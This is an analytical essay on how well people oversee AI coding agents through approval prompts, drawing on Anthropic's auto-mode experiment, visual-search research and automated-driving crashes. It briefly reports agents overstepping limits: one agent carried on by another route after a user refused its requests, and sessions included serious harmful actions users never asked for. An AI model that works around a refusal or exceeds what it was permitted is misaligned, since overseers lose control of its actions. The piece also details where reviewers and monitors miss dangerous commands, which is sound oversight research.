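The agent recommends its harmful proposals just as it recommends its harmless ones, so its recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds that a proposal is harmful. The reviewer has only the base rate and their own inspection to go on. In the formula for optimal weighting, the agent counts as an aid with a d′ of 0, so the d′ of the pair equals the reviewer's own. A reviewer who copies the agent therefore approves every proposal, including the harmful ones, while copying a good decision aid would usually make them right about which cases are dangerous.

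An agent's track record matters because it determines the base rate of harmful actions. The fact that a prompt appears can also be informative, since the software runs most read-only commands without requiring approval. But this applies equally to every prompt, so it does not help the reviewer pick out the harmful actions.

### A dangerous command in every session

The 13.6% catch rate in the earlier worked example comes from an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

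The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions. Anthropic's automated reviewer, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

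If a tester had reviewed every command that auto mode allowed, the combined catch rate would have been 89.6%, barely higher than auto mode's alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, where a second reviewer would have been most useful. Perhaps the commands that auto mode allowed looked less dangerous to any reviewer.

Testers also caught dangerous commands less often later in a session. They refused about 17% of those that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while auto mode's catch rate stayed flat.

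### How far to trust the result

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a command that would wipe a developer's disk put nothing of their own at risk, so they had little to gain from checking carefully. Developers working on their own projects have more to lose and may check more closely. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

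The commands were "clearly dangerous", so they didn't include actions that are harmful only because the user didn't ask for them. Developers may be better than an automated reviewer at catching those because they know what they asked for, though they still have to notice that a command goes further. When Anthropic examined real cases that its automated reviewer had missed, the reviewer had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

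Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so we cannot calculate their sensitivity (d′). If they refused 13.6% of harmless commands, the same rate as for harmful ones, their d′ was 0. If they refused 3%, as in the earlier worked example, it was 0.8, and if they refused 0.1%, it was 2.0. In the last case, they could tell harmful commands from harmless ones fairly well but rarely refused any, so the remedy would be different.

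The experiment did not vary time pressure either, so it cannot show whether hurrying caused the misses.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between testers who saw it early and others who saw it late. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomised the timing. If it did not, the rate could have fallen without anyone becoming less careful. Suppose that half of the testers read slowly and catch 29% of dangerous commands, while the other half click quickly and catch 5%. Early in the session, the average is 17%. If only the fast clickers get through 50 prompts before the session ends, the later average is 5%.

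Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the figures in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default in its product, and argued that the change would make users safer. In the same article, it still recommended that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

None of these objections seems strong enough to overturn the main finding. Even if developers in their own projects were three times as likely as the testers to catch such commands, they would miss 59% of them. Auto mode's advantage on these commands is also convincing, because it and the testers reviewed the same ones. The decline over a session is less certain, and the experiment gives no evidence of its cause.

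### How users answer real prompts

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use; it had earlier reported 93%. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless review because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Anthropic still takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

The company contrasts this with plans, in which the agent outlines what it intends to do and asks for approval. Users reject 39% of plans, so they are willing to refuse an agent when they disagree with it, but this doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully than commands. They have more reasons to reject a plan, because it can be harmless and still not be what they wanted. Rejecting a plan may also be a normal way to ask for a better version, whereas refusing a command holds up work already under way.

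People may never be asked to approve many harmful actions. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approval prompts switched off. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to let shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules were very broad, for example allowing any Python program, which can do almost anything on the machine.

Reviewers therefore catch a smaller share of all harmful actions than of those that reach a prompt. If a quarter of harmful actions occur in sessions without prompts, a reviewer who catches 90% of those they see would catch 67.5% overall. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of those they see, as the testers did, would catch about 10% overall.

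Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

This comparison is based on real work, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier tasks. The percentages describe only flagged sessions, so they do not measure how common such harm is overall. Users' own rules may also have let some of the harmful actions run without a prompt. Auto mode ignores the broadest of those rules, so part of its advantage could come from reviewing actions that no person was asked to approve.

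All of these figures concern one company's product. Users of other agents see different prompts and may answer them differently.

### A higher catch rate in everyday tasks

People did much better in an experiment with plainer requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people who did not work in software and had them supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. In one group, 34 participants approved or refused each of 18 actions, described in ordinary language. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

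These participants refused 59.6% of the actions that went too far and 5.9% of the necessary ones. They could tell the two kinds apart moderately well (d′ of about 1.8) but leaned towards approval (criterion of about 0.7). They spent about eight seconds per request on average.

The catch rate varied widely between actions. Only seven of the 34 let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling, but 30 let it call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, though many people would probably welcome it. Excluding the call, the catch rate rises to 68%.

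Several differences could explain why these participants caught over four times the share that the testers did. The requests were easy to understand, the session was short, and 39% of the actions should have been refused, so participants saw one every few requests. The kind of action also differed. Together, the two experiments show that catch rates depend heavily on the setting, but not which difference mattered most.

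One comparison in Yan's experiment suggests that making bad requests more common does not by itself lead people to refuse a larger share of them. For another 44 participants, an AI model approved eight of the necessary actions itself and left them the other ten requests, seven of which went too far. These participants refused 53.9% of those seven, no better than the group that answered all 18 requests. They may not have realised how many of the requests they saw were bad.

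### Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity mostly through visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with images somewhat like those baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did (as recounted in Kunar, 2022, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*).

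Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later reviewed the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

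The rarity of targets seems to affect how much evidence people demand more than their ability to see targets. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was about 1.8 standard deviations higher, while their sensitivity did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average shift is probably smaller. Under the formula given earlier, the best criterion also shifts somewhat when targets are rare.

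People also seem more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Harmful commands also come in many kinds, and a programmer who has learned to look out for deletions may never have seen a command that leaks a password.

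Some misses are slips. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked 20 people to look for tools among pictures of other objects. Those who could not change an answer missed 10% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 31% when only 2% did. Those who could press a key to correct their previous answer missed 4% and 10% in the same conditions. They had often noticed the tool just after pressing "absent". A programmer who presses yes a moment too soon usually can't correct the answer, because the command is already running. However, Kunar cites several later experiments in which people still missed a larger share of rare targets than of common ones after correcting their slips, so slips do not explain every miss.

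### Rare targets with an automated aid

An aid can make detection worse when it fails to mark a target. Kunar trained students to look for cancers in mammograms, 10% of which contained one. A computer aid marked suspicious areas with a red box, but it left a fifth of the cancers unmarked and put the box in the wrong place for another fifth. In the first experiment, participants missed the most cancers when the aid drew no box.

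In the experiment, about 3% of the images without a box contained a cancer, compared with 26% of those with one. People therefore had good reason to demand more evidence when there was no box, even though this made them miss cancers. Like a missing box, an agent's proposal implies that nothing is wrong, but an approver who becomes less suspicious because the agent has proposed an action has no such justification.

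Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett point out in *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs* that few researchers have studied rare targets and automated aids together. In their experiment, people judged whether bars were short or long. An aid improved participants' sensitivity but did not make them more efficient once response time was taken into account.

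These results may not transfer directly to approval prompts, partly because of feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger criterion shift in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. Repeatedly hearing that "no target" was correct probably strengthens the habit of giving that answer. Without feedback, people in some classification tasks do the opposite and count more things as targets when real ones become rare. When an approved command appears to work, that may serve as feedback that approving it was right.

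Rarity is also unlikely to explain most of the testers' misses. People in visual search experiments typically miss 30% to 40% of rare targets, while the testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Many testers may not have read the command, or may not have understood it.

### What could explain the fall over a session

If the decline from 17% to 5% was real, it could have several causes. After seeing only harmless commands, testers may have come to expect more of them (rarity). They may have grown tired (fatigue) or stopped noticing prompts that all looked alike (habituation). They may also have decided, reasonably, that further checks were not worth their time. Each explanation predicts a different result if researchers change the experiment.

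| Explanation | Change to the experiment | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | Plant more dangerous commands among the same number of prompts | The catch rate falls less |
| Fatigue | Give testers a rest partway through | The catch rate recovers after the rest |
| Habituation | Change how the prompts look partway through | The catch rate recovers for a while |
| Reasonable skipping | Pay testers for each dangerous command they catch | The catch rate rises throughout |
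| Fast clickers see more prompts | Choose the position of the dangerous command at random and make all sessions equally long | The fall disappears |

The explanations can overlap, since a tester who expects harmless commands may also find them boring. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, a message asked whether they had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and this accounted for much of the apparent effect of rarity. Dewis and colleagues still think rarity has some direct effect, which is a more cautious conclusion than their title suggests.

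Records of harmless commands that testers refused would also help explain why their catch rate fell. Suppose testers refused 3% of harmless commands early in the session, when they caught 17% of harmful ones. Their d′, which measures how well they told the two apart, would be about 0.9. If they later became more reluctant to refuse anything but could tell commands apart as well as before, their false refusal rate would have fallen to about 0.5% by the time their catch rate reached 5%. If their false refusal rate stayed at 3%, their d′ would have fallen to about 0.2, which would suggest that they had almost stopped examining the commands.

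More time would not necessarily help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe's team tried to reduce the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. One was to force people to answer more slowly. The only one that increased detection was adding short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people received feedback, and it also increased false alarms. This suggests that expectations matter more than speed in visual search. Time may matter more when people check an agent's commands, because a long command may take longer to check than a picture.

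### When programmers say they look closely

In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of the programmers asked about permissions said they look more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. About three in ten said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. If these answers are accurate, programmers should catch obviously destructive commands more often than subtle ones.

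In the survey, 82.2% of respondents said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The testers also worked in a controlled environment, so their catch rate may understate how well they would do on a machine they care about.

A third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the real share is probably higher. The interviews suggest several reasons. One programmer stopped worrying about permissions after seeing many similar requests, which fits both habituation and a reasonable belief that the next request will be harmless too. Another read requests carefully and found it exhausting. Another said they had three hours to deliver something and read nothing, then tested the result and shipped it.

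That last programmer replaced checks before each action with one check at the end. A test at the end may catch faulty code before anyone uses the program, but it cannot undo a deletion or a leak. In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes skip the agent's reasoning or read only part of it because of time, fatigue or too much information, so people in a hurry can also miss context that would help them judge a command.

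Refusing a request may not prevent the harm. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent eventually stopped asking but continued the work, apparently by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still within the limits they had set. Salerno and colleagues note that agents often look for an alternative after a refusal. This is useful if the person objected only to the method, but someone who objected to the goal has to recognise it again in the next command.

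## Where driving differs from approving an agent's actions

Much of what researchers know about stepping in at short notice comes from automated driving. A driver whose car steers itself is like a programmer whose agent writes code, because both must notice when a system they rely on, and which is usually right, makes a mistake. But a car keeps moving while the driver decides what to do, whereas an agent waits at an approval step. Some other differences make the approver's job harder than the driver's.

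### What the driver still has to do

In its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0, where the driver does everything, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere a person could. The system performs the complete driving task only at Level 3 and above.

At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly and take over immediately when necessary. The car may give no warning before it makes a mistake. Some Level 2 systems require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, while others, such as Ford's BlueCruise, allow hands-free driving. In both cases, the car acts unless the driver intervenes, an arrangement called management by exception.

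At Level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions. The driver can stop watching the road but has to take over when the car signals. At Levels 4 and 5, safety no longer depends on the driver taking over.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for asking the driver to take over from a system that keeps the car in its lane on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h. When the system reaches its limits, it issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving. It must escalate the demand within four seconds. If the driver does not take over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began, and stops with its hazard lights on. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², normally the maximum allowed for this manoeuvre, takes roughly another 160 metres.

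The car must also check that the driver is available. It must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself.

### How long drivers take to respond

Takeover time runs from the car's request, or from the start of the hazard if there is no request, until the driver first uses the brake, the wheel or a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants in total. The experiments gave 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the slowest came from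 an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

The table shows the average effect of changing one condition within an experiment.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | 1.35 s slower |
| The driver is holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| The driver is doing a visual task with their hands free | 0.29 s slower |
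| The car requests a takeover, compared with no request | 0.58 s faster |
| The driver is taking over for the second time | 1.00 s faster |

Drivers who had more time took longer to respond, averaging 3.95 seconds in the least urgent situations and 2.25 in the most urgent. This does not mean that they responded badly. Zhang and colleagues distinguish how quickly a driver can act from how quickly the driver wants to, and point out that unhurried drivers check their mirrors or adjust their seating position first.

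The ten seconds in the UN regulation are nearly four times the overall average response time, but that doesn't show they are enough. Crashes depend on the slowest responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep. The averages also exclude people who never responded. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, where a slow response hurts nobody, and many tested the same people repeatedly, which makes their responses faster. Some of the quickest responses were themselves dangerous because the driver braked or steered too hard. Zhang and colleagues therefore say their results cannot determine how much time is safe.

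### Watching the road without acting

Getting drivers to look at the road solves only part of the problem. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments run for the carmaker Volvo with 106 drivers. The drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to intervene.

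Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the object, despite explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibilities. Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the object but did not understand that they needed to act. With only 76 drivers, the true rate in such conditions could plausibly be from about 19% to 39%, but even 19% is high for people who were looking straight at the hazard.

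Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. People who no longer perform a task lose track of the situation, and over longer periods they may lose skill, so they perform worse when they have to step in. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* (2025) summarises evidence that drivers' gaze wanders more in hands-off Level 2 cars and they glance less often at areas that matter for safety. In the simulator experiment reported in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), drivers responded later and closer to a collision when using the automation than when driving manually, for all three hazards that developed. Most drivers anticipated hazards when driving manually.

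The most useful finding here for approval steps is Victor and colleagues' distinction between looking and understanding. A camera in the car would have shown nothing wrong with the drivers' gaze. Manzey and colleagues found a similar "looking-but-not-seeing" with diagnostic aids.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph while an operator supervised from the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

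| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards the phone |
| 5.6 | The system detects the pedestrian, but never correctly identifies her |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, and an attentive driver could see her |
| About 2 | The last moment at which full braking would stop the car in time |
| 1.2 | The system recognises that a collision is imminent, but holds off braking for one second |
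| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

The operator was streaming a video on a phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. One look, on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, lasted 26.5 seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Zhang and colleagues' average of 2.25 seconds for urgent situations is broadly consistent with this, although most of their drivers received a takeover request and the Tempe operator would have had to spot the pedestrian unprompted.

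Moray and Inagaki's warning against calling someone complacent merely because they missed a failure hardly applies here. Hazards on a city street can require a response within four seconds, so no reasonable schedule of checks would include a gap of 26.5 seconds.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. Uber had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking, which interfered with Uber's equipment, and did not fully replace their functions. If the automated system held off braking in an emergency, avoiding a crash depended on whether the operator was watching the road.

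Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the NTSB notes that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails.

### Investigations since 2025

Crashes involving cars on sale to the public show a similar pattern. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two collisions, which the board considered on 31 March 2026, in which Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles on highways. Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal Crash Investigation* reports that in San Antonio in February 2024, the driver was looking at the car's infotainment display just before hitting a Honda at 74 mph and killing its driver. The second crash, eight days later in Philadelphia, killed two people.

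The NTSB found that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. CNN (2026) reported that neither the drivers nor the cars braked or tried to steer away, and that the driver-monitoring systems did not detect glances away from the road. The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence about automation by itself, because that driver could have crashed an ordinary car too. The NTSB found that the driver had been drinking, was probably using a phone, and was travelling about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone.

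Tesla's Level 2 systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, have led to many more investigations. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) report that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined nearly 1,000 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. They also quote a Tesla president who tested Autopilot in 2016 and kept missing exits while "immersed in emails or calls". In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. Xinhua reported that regulators were reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes. In six of these, the car had run a red light and hit another vehicle.

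NHTSA opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes between 2016 and June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). The latest was into a crash in Katy, Texas, in which a Tesla struck a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. In November, Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) reported further deaths in federal filings, but redactions limited what the public could learn about them.

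A report that the driving system was on during a crash does not establish that the driver was inattentive. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, July 2026) describes a case in which the driver had intervened. Because crash investigations leave out the trips on which drivers stepped in successfully, they can show how supervision fails but not how often it fails.

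In interviews with Tesla users for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one driver recalled listening to music or talking on the phone and forgetting to nudge the wheel, until the car beeped and switched the automation off. An approval prompt has no comparable check. It requires an answer, but a programmer can give one while thinking about something else.

### Why approving should be easier

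The largest difference is that a car keeps moving while the driver is distracted, travelling about 100 metres at 45 mph during a five-second glance at a phone. An agent waits at an approval prompt, so a programmer who looks away, even for five hours, only delays the work. Distraction alone should therefore do much less harm at a prompt than in a car, though it can still do harm if the programmer comes back and presses yes without reading.

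A driver faces a physical deadline, whereas an approver's deadline usually comes from their own impatience. Approvers can nearly always read a command properly if they want to, so slow reactions should cause few misses. Takeover times measured in seconds are therefore little direct help in predicting approvals. Zhang and colleagues' distinction between how fast people can act and how fast they want to act is more useful. Unhurried drivers use spare time to look around, probably because a mistake could injure them. Many approvers have far more time but choose not to use it, as Salerno and colleagues' survey of programmers suggests, and giving them even more would not change that choice.

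Refusing an agent's command is also easier than taking over a car. The driver has to steer and brake well from the first moment, and some of the fastest takeovers in Zhang and colleagues' data were hazardous. The approver only has to press no and can work out the next step afterwards. Equally suspicious people should therefore stop more bad actions at a prompt than on the road.

Many of an agent's actions are reversible, which also helps the approver. Programmers can undo a bad edit if they keep earlier versions of the file, but a driver can't undo a collision. Missed errors should therefore do less damage on average at approval steps than in driving, and a programmer who barely checks reversible edits may be using their time sensibly. That habit becomes dangerous when it carries over to the minority of commands that are irreversible, such as sending a message or deleting the only copy of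 a database.

### Why approving should be harder

A driver can usually see danger by looking at the road. The NTSB found that streetlights would have lit the pedestrian in Tempe well enough to be seen and that nothing blocked the operator's view. A harmful command may look the same as a harmless one, because the danger depends on what the agent did several steps earlier or on which computer will run the command. Attention alone should therefore be less effective for an approver than for a driver. In signal-detection terms, even a careful approver may have a low d′, because the prompt lacks the evidence they need.

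Drivers also get faster and clearer feedback. If a car drifts out of its lane or brakes too late, the driver notices within seconds. This probably helps drivers learn what their car does badly, although the Tempe and BlueCruise crashes show that they can still become complacent about rare failures. Approvers seldom get such feedback, so they will probably take longer to learn how reliable an agent is than drivers take to learn how reliable a car is.

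Nearly everyone who supervises a car can drive, so they can judge how well the car is driving. But many people use agents because they could not do the task themselves, or could not do it quickly. Someone who has never managed a database may read every word of a command that alters one and still not know whether it is safe. They will probably catch fewer errors. They will often be right to think that the agent knows better, but this gives them no way to recognise when it doesn't.

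An agent's actions are also much more varied than a car's. A car can only steer, speed up or slow down, and many of its hazards are familiar, while an agent can do almost anything a person can do with a computer. Drivers in Zhang and colleagues' analysis responded about a second faster when they had taken over once before, often in the same scenario. Practice should help approvers less, because the next harmful command may look nothing like earlier ones.

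A Level 3 car requests a takeover when it has reached a limit, so nearly every request needs a response. Most approval prompts, by contrast, concern harmless actions, and people learn to treat them as routine. Experiments on takeover requests will therefore tend to overstate how seriously people take approval prompts.

A Level 2 driver may go a whole trip without having to intervene, which leaves plenty of time for attention to drift. An approver may have to answer a prompt every few minutes, or even every few seconds. These interruptions should reduce the drifting that Bainbridge described in plant operators, but they also give approvers practice in saying yes. We should therefore expect fewer approvers than drivers to stop paying attention altogether, but more to answer by reflex. Reflexive answers may be one reason testers' catch rate fell over a session in Anthropic's experiment.

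### Failing to act and pressing yes

An inattentive driver mainly makes errors of omission, by not braking when the car fails to. Approving a bad command is an error of commission, because the harm happens only if the approver says yes. Skitka's lessons about the two kinds of error reduced only errors of commission, so such lessons may help approvers more than drivers. However, one experiment with students is weak evidence for this.

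In practice, the boundary between monitoring and approving is less sharp. A programmer who presses yes 50 times an hour without reading has in effect stopped supervising, even though each approval is an action. Driving research can help explain how that programmer's attention lapsed, but it cannot predict how often the lapse will end in a yes, because a car keeps going without an inattentive driver pressing anything.

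The table shows how far results about Level 2 drivers should carry over to different ways of overseeing an agent.

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Main harmful error | How well driving results carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts unless someone stops it | The action goes ahead | Omission | Best |
| The prompt lapses into consent after a time limit | The action goes ahead once the time is up | Omission or commission | Partly |
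| The prompt waits for an answer | The action stays blocked | Commission | Least |

Someone who lets an agent run and watches its output is doing much the same job as a Level 2 driver. The results on wandering gaze, late responses and looking without acting should apply, at least in direction. The person watching may do worse than the driver, because danger is harder to spot in text on a screen than on a road, and a fast agent can finish a destructive command before anyone has read it.

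### When silence becomes consent

Suppose a company adds a time limit to its approval prompts, so that the agent goes ahead if nobody answers within one minute. The company still calls this human approval, but the system now continues when the person does nothing, as it does in a Level 2 car.

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of the harmful proposals they look at, about the share that Yan's participants refused, and is away or busy for 30% of prompts. If prompts wait for an answer, the reviewer eventually sees them all and catches 60% of the harmful ones. If unanswered prompts count as approval, the reviewer catches 60% of the 70% they see, or 42% overall. To catch 60% overall, they would then have to catch 86% of the harmful proposals they look at.

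Review could improve somewhat, because people no longer have to press yes to keep the work moving and can save their effort for suspicious cases. Lorenz and colleagues found that people checked for longer when they had only a veto, which also suggests an improvement, but those participants were there to do the task. In everyday work, ignoring the prompt would become the easiest way to approve, so reviewers would probably look at fewer prompts as they came to trust the agent. The company also couldn't tell from its records whether someone had read and accepted a command or nobody had seen it.

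The average response time is a poor basis for choosing the time limit, for the same reason that average takeover times don't show how long a driver needs. If reviewers answer 90% of prompts within 20 seconds and the rest after a meeting, a one-minute limit seems generous but lets one in ten proposals go through unseen.

UN Regulation 157 has the opposite rule, under which the car eventually stops if the driver does not respond. An agent could follow the same rule by treating an unanswered prompt as a refusal, which for most commands would only cause a delay. Stopping is not always safe, however. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes cars that stopped on freeways before the impacts. An agent that stops halfway through moving a live database could similarly leave a service broken. For such tasks, the person needs to approve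 the whole operation before it begins, or the agent needs a safe way to back out. For planned events such as a motorway exit, the regulation similarly requires the car to ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before the exit if the driver does not respond.

### One person overseeing several agents

When one person oversees several agents, each prompt can still wait, so the harmful error is still one of commission. But leaving a prompt unanswered delays that agent's work, and the reviewer now has a queue of prompts.

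If each agent works for five minutes between prompts and a proper check takes 30 seconds, a reviewer who did nothing else could keep at most 11 agents busy, because each agent needs 30 seconds of attention in every 330-second cycle. Cutting the check to five seconds would raise the limit to 61. An employer who counts completed tasks would see a large gain from the shorter checks, but the harm they let through might not appear for months.

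The reviewer also loses track of what each agent is doing. Someone who returns to an agent after answering prompts from ten others has to work out what it was trying to do, and is out of the loop in much the same way as a Level 3 driver who looks up from a film. Driving research is therefore more relevant here than to a programmer who has followed a single agent all morning and may recognise that a command does not fit the task. The extra 1.33 seconds that drivers needed when holding a device will not apply to reviewers, but they will probably also need extra time after switching from another task, and the queue discourages them from taking it.

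If the agents act unless stopped, the person is like a Level 2 driver with several roads to watch. The agents compete for the person's attention, and Parasuraman and colleagues' participants missed failures under that condition. This arrangement is therefore likely to produce the lowest catch rates of those considered here.

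## What makes an action checkable in the time available

A reviewer overseeing ten agents, or one agent under a deadline, will check whether an action is sound only if the check seems worth the time and effort. Checking a command that lists the files in a folder takes about a second. Checking `python3 setup.py` takes longer because the reviewer has to open the script it runs and read it.

By the rule given earlier, a check is worth making if p × L × Δ > w × t. Designers can shorten the check (t) or make it more likely to reveal the harm (Δ), and employers can make reviewers bear more of the loss (L). If the rule describes how people behave, reviewers should review well when a check takes little time relative to the stakes, and warnings alone should achieve little because they change none of these quantities.

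### Cheaper checks and warnings to be careful

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested the first half of this prediction in five experiments with 731 people (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was usually right 80% of the time. They accepted more of its wrong answers in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Drawing the AI's route on the maze made no clear difference to over-reliance in small or medium-sized mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones, which took the most effort to solve unaided.

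The form of the explanation mattered because it changed how hard the answer was to check. A wrong route always crossed a wall, so people could find the mistake by following the line. The same route written as a list of directions was harder to check, and people who saw it accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no route. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit. Raising the reward for a correct answer from one cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

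Stakes had a similar effect in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021). Participants chose vehicles for missions with the help of an automated aid, and could verify its advice with a calculator for a small financial penalty. When a decision carried a higher risk, they checked more often and rejected more of the wrong advice.

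*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), which used a similar task, describes a system that detected when people's trust was misplaced and told them to take their time and check the display carefully. Showing people more of the aid's reasoning made their use of its advice more accurate, but these warnings did not. Skitka's students likewise ignored the word "Verify" beside each instruction.

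The maze results are a best case for approval prompts, because the evidence of every mistake was on the screen. An agent's description of a command may leave out what makes it harmful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about agents and files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not give them enough information to make an informed decision. Prompts typically show a command without showing what it will do to the user's files.

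### Showing the consequences of an action

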